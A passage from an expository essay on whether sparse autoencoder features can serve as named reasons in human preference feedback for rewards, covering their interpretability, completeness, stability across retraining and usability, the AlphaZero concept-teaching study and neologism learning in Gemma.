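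The rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest when few units were active at once. Wang and colleagues then selected the units that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero.

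These figures show that a good description score cannot replace testing what happens when the feature is changed. For feedback, that test should measure the effect on the reward instead of on the text. The figures compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show how often a particular well-named unit does what its name implies.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies to such results that autoencoders may be weak tools for acting on concepts people already know, but are powerful for discovering ones they don't. Feature feedback could use them for discovery. If an autoencoder led a designer to suspect that a reward depends on apologies, the designer could collect new examples of apologies, train a separate detector on them, and put that detector on the list of features instead of the original unit. The concept would then be named before its detector was trained,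 as with feature traces.

### What do the names leave out?

Even if every name on a list is accurate, the reward may also depend on something the list omits, as it did in the study by Movva and colleagues.

Making the list longer helps, but it is hard to know when to stop. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes by adding units from a larger one to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a unit improved the reconstruction of the network's activity, that unit contained information the smaller autoencoder had missed. They tried this with eight autoencoders of 768 to 98,304 units on the language model GPT-2, and with two on a newer model. The larger autoencoders contained many such units, including some unlike anything in the smaller ones.

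Good reconstruction does not guarantee a complete list of features either. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder to find them. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, the TopK type described earlier, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost only the most common features.

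Named features can explain most of the variance in a reward and still miss rare events. This would be a serious weakness, because rare events can matter a great deal. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car in one drive in 1,000, and the reward drops by 10 points when this happens. These drops add only 0.1 to the variance of the reward. If the named features account for a variance of 4, they explain 98% of the total without covering pedestrians at all. A test of completeness should therefore include deliberately chosen cases that are rare and dangerous.

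A designer can also keep track of what is missing by writing the reward as

R = θ · Φ + U

where U is the part that no named feature explains. If the difference in U accounts for most of the preference between two drives, the car should ask only for a comparison, because the true answer to the feature question would be "none of these".

### Would the same features come back?

Stability matters because a company may retrain its autoencoder after collecting a year of people's answers about the features. The company can reuse those answers only if the new units measure the same things as the old ones.

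To test this, researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start and find each original unit's closest match in the new one. They compare the units' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, and often count 0.7 or more as a match. That threshold is lenient for feedback, because at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) recommends reporting a score for how closely whole sets of features agree. A score near 1 means that separate runs found almost the same set.

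The share of an autoencoder's features that reappear when it is retrained varies widely with its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% reappeared with 131,000 units, while *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% with 15 units. The number of units active at once also matters. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active units, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. These results favour feature queries, which need only a short list of features.

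Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence of larger autoencoders. They trained 96 copies of an autoencoder with 16,384 units on GPT-2. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other copies, but most units reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable units mattered much less, since switching off stable units made next-word prediction far worse than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

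The unstable units mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Such details may be unimportant for predicting text but still affect a reward, as OpenAI's trouble with the word "goblin" suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable units covered much the same region of the network's activity in every copy, but divided it differently. This is the mixing problem from the lorry example. The region as a whole may have a definite effect on the reward even when a different unit is responsible after each retraining.

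Better methods can reduce this instability. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, choose the active units by solving a small optimisation problem for each input instead of using a single encoding step. This made the features 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six ordinary autoencoders. Stability is also fairly predictable from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the method in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* ranks them correctly about 87% of the time, so a designer could leave features that look unstable off the list.

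Resizing the autoencoder causes a different kind of change. Leask and colleagues trained small autoencoders on the directions of a larger one's units and found that many units split into simpler parts. A unit for "Einstein", for example, split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". To explain this, they use an example of coloured shapes, in which a small autoencoder may have three units for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two units. A larger one can have nine units, one for each combination, so the same square activates only one. Training rewards having fewer active units, so it favours the nine combinations.

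Someone who chose a blue square because it was blue could give that reason with the small autoencoder. With the larger one, the only suitable answer would be "blue square", so the machine would learn nothing about blue circles. Neither set of units is wrong, and Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective. They suggest trying several sizes to see which suits the task. For feedback, the best size would be the one whose units most closely match the reasons people give.

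The effect of resizing may also depend on the autoencoder's position in the network, which would matter here because rewards usually come from the end. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found that, in a model that processes descriptions of molecules, doubling the autoencoder's units preserved more than 80% of the features in the first layer but only 55–65% in deeper layers.

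### Can ordinary people use the names?

Usability has the least evidence of the four, because language models usually judge the names. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such judgements predict how much explanations help people. Participants learned to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. One group studied only examples, another had explanations written by language models, and a third had short explanations written by experts.

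Language-model judges rated the machine-written explanations higher than hand-crafted templates from earlier research, but people who read the machine-written explanations did no better than those who studied alone. The experts' explanations helped only the learners who had been stronger at the start. These results are exploratory, and a strategy is harder to explain than a feature, but they are a good reason to test feature names on people.

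The rationality coefficient for feature answers could provide a direct test, though none of the studies described here has tried it. An experimenter would learn each participant's weights from ordinary comparisons, using the machine's features as inputs. The participant would then choose one option from each new pair and pick the named feature most responsible for that choice. The experimenter would find the value of β_f that makes those feature answers most probable under Basu and colleagues' formula, with the absolute value around the whole product.

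The pilot study by Basu and colleagues suggested a coefficient of about 3.8 for hand-written driving features. If one of two features contributed half a point more to a preference than the other, a person with this coefficient would correctly name it 87% of the time. The figure would be 62% with a coefficient of 1 and 50% with a coefficient of 0.

The value of 3.8 is only a rough benchmark for other tasks, because the coefficient depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every weight, for example, halves the coefficient. A fairer comparison would give the same people hand-written names for some pairs and machine-made names for others, with both rewards on the same scale. If the coefficient were low for both, people would probably be poor at knowing their own reasons, but if it were low only for the machine's features, the problem would be in the names or the features.

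The experimenter should also ask other people to guess each participant's reasons from the pair and the choice. If their guesses produced an equally high coefficient, participants might only be giving reasons that sound plausible, as the women who rated the job applicant did. The experiment need not be large. In the example with a half-point gap, 200 independent answers would be enough to estimate a coefficient of 3.8 to within about 0.8. Basu and colleagues asked the same number of feature queries in their main user study.

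How high the coefficient needs to be depends on the value the machine assumes. In the earlier worked update, the car assumed 2.5, and feature 1 was the right answer for a passenger with weights of (0.8, 0.2). On average, that passenger's answers would move the car's estimate towards the true weights only if at least 71% of them named feature 1, which corresponds to an actual coefficient of about 0.66.

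If the car used 0.66 in its formula, an answer naming feature 1 would raise the probability it assigns to the true weights only to 0.65, instead of 0.80. But unreliable answers would no longer move that probability in the wrong direction on average. A vague name can therefore still be useful if the machine's formula accounts for how vague it is.

This works only if people's mistakes are random, unlike those caused by the feature mislabelled "speed". The experimenter should therefore also record which feature people choose when they don't choose the one the formula predicts. If they keep making the same mistake, that suggests a name is wrong, whereas scattered mistakes suggest that the names are vague.

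### Teaching people the machine's concepts

If a name fails these tests, a designer can improve it, drop the feature, or try to teach people what the feature measures. The best-known experiment in such teaching used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in its network and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders.

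They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activity. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers looked for a direction along which its chosen continuation scored at least as high as a worse one at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ is the network's activity in the better continuation, and z⁻ is its activity in the worse one. The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that a good plan avoids. Among the directions that satisfied these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values.

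They then kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know them, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these did not seem new to human chess.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. These are the numbers of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move:

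| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose a different one.

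Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were only four participants. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have tested this, but the study with people didn't include one. The researchers did make this comparison when they taught the earlier version of the program, which learned much less from random positions.

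The grandmasters never saw names for the concepts, and the researchers found them hard to describe, summarising one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". This suggests that people can learn a concept from a few examples, even if it has no good name. A car could show its passenger several pairs of clips that differ in a learned feature, then refer to the feature by a number or a made-up word.

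However, the study needed only a few teachable concepts and could discard the rest. A reward that kept only its most teachable features might be usable but very incomplete. The study also tested whether grandmasters could find a move, not whether they could tell which concept made them prefer it.

### New words for new concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for machine concepts. They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume a machine's concept is the same as theirs, while a new word reminds them that it may differ. They reject the objection that existing words are enough, because a long description is awkward to use repeatedly or combine with other words. People must also be able to learn the new word, which is one reason Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters.

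Researchers added a word to the language model Gemma to stand for what Gemma itself considers a good answer. They trained only the numbers that represent the new word, using answers that Gemma had scored high or low. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The difference is small, and the experiment showed that the model could use the word, not that a person could learn it.

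In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to describe seven such words, each trained to produce one kind of answer, such as a short or flattering one. They checked each description by putting it in the request in place of the new word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change and Gemma's longer descriptions produced 83%.

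This is a useful test of whether a description is faithful, but a description can pass it and still mislead people. Gemma suggested "lack" as one synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and another model, Gemini, also gave much shorter answers. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so a user who liked short answers would probably not choose it in a feature query.

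Ordinary users will learn a new word only if it is worth the effort. Someone who uses the same household robot every day might learn two or three, especially if the words also helped with corrections, but a taxi passenger would not. An experimenter could measure the benefit by estimating the coefficient described above before and after a short lesson.

A grandmaster has a reason to adopt AlphaZero's concepts, because they help to win games, but a passenger has no similar reason to start judging drives by whatever the car's network measures. If the network has picked up something that already influenced the passenger's choices, a lesson could help them notice it. But the lesson could also create a new preference, as naming the laptop might have done for people who did not care about it.
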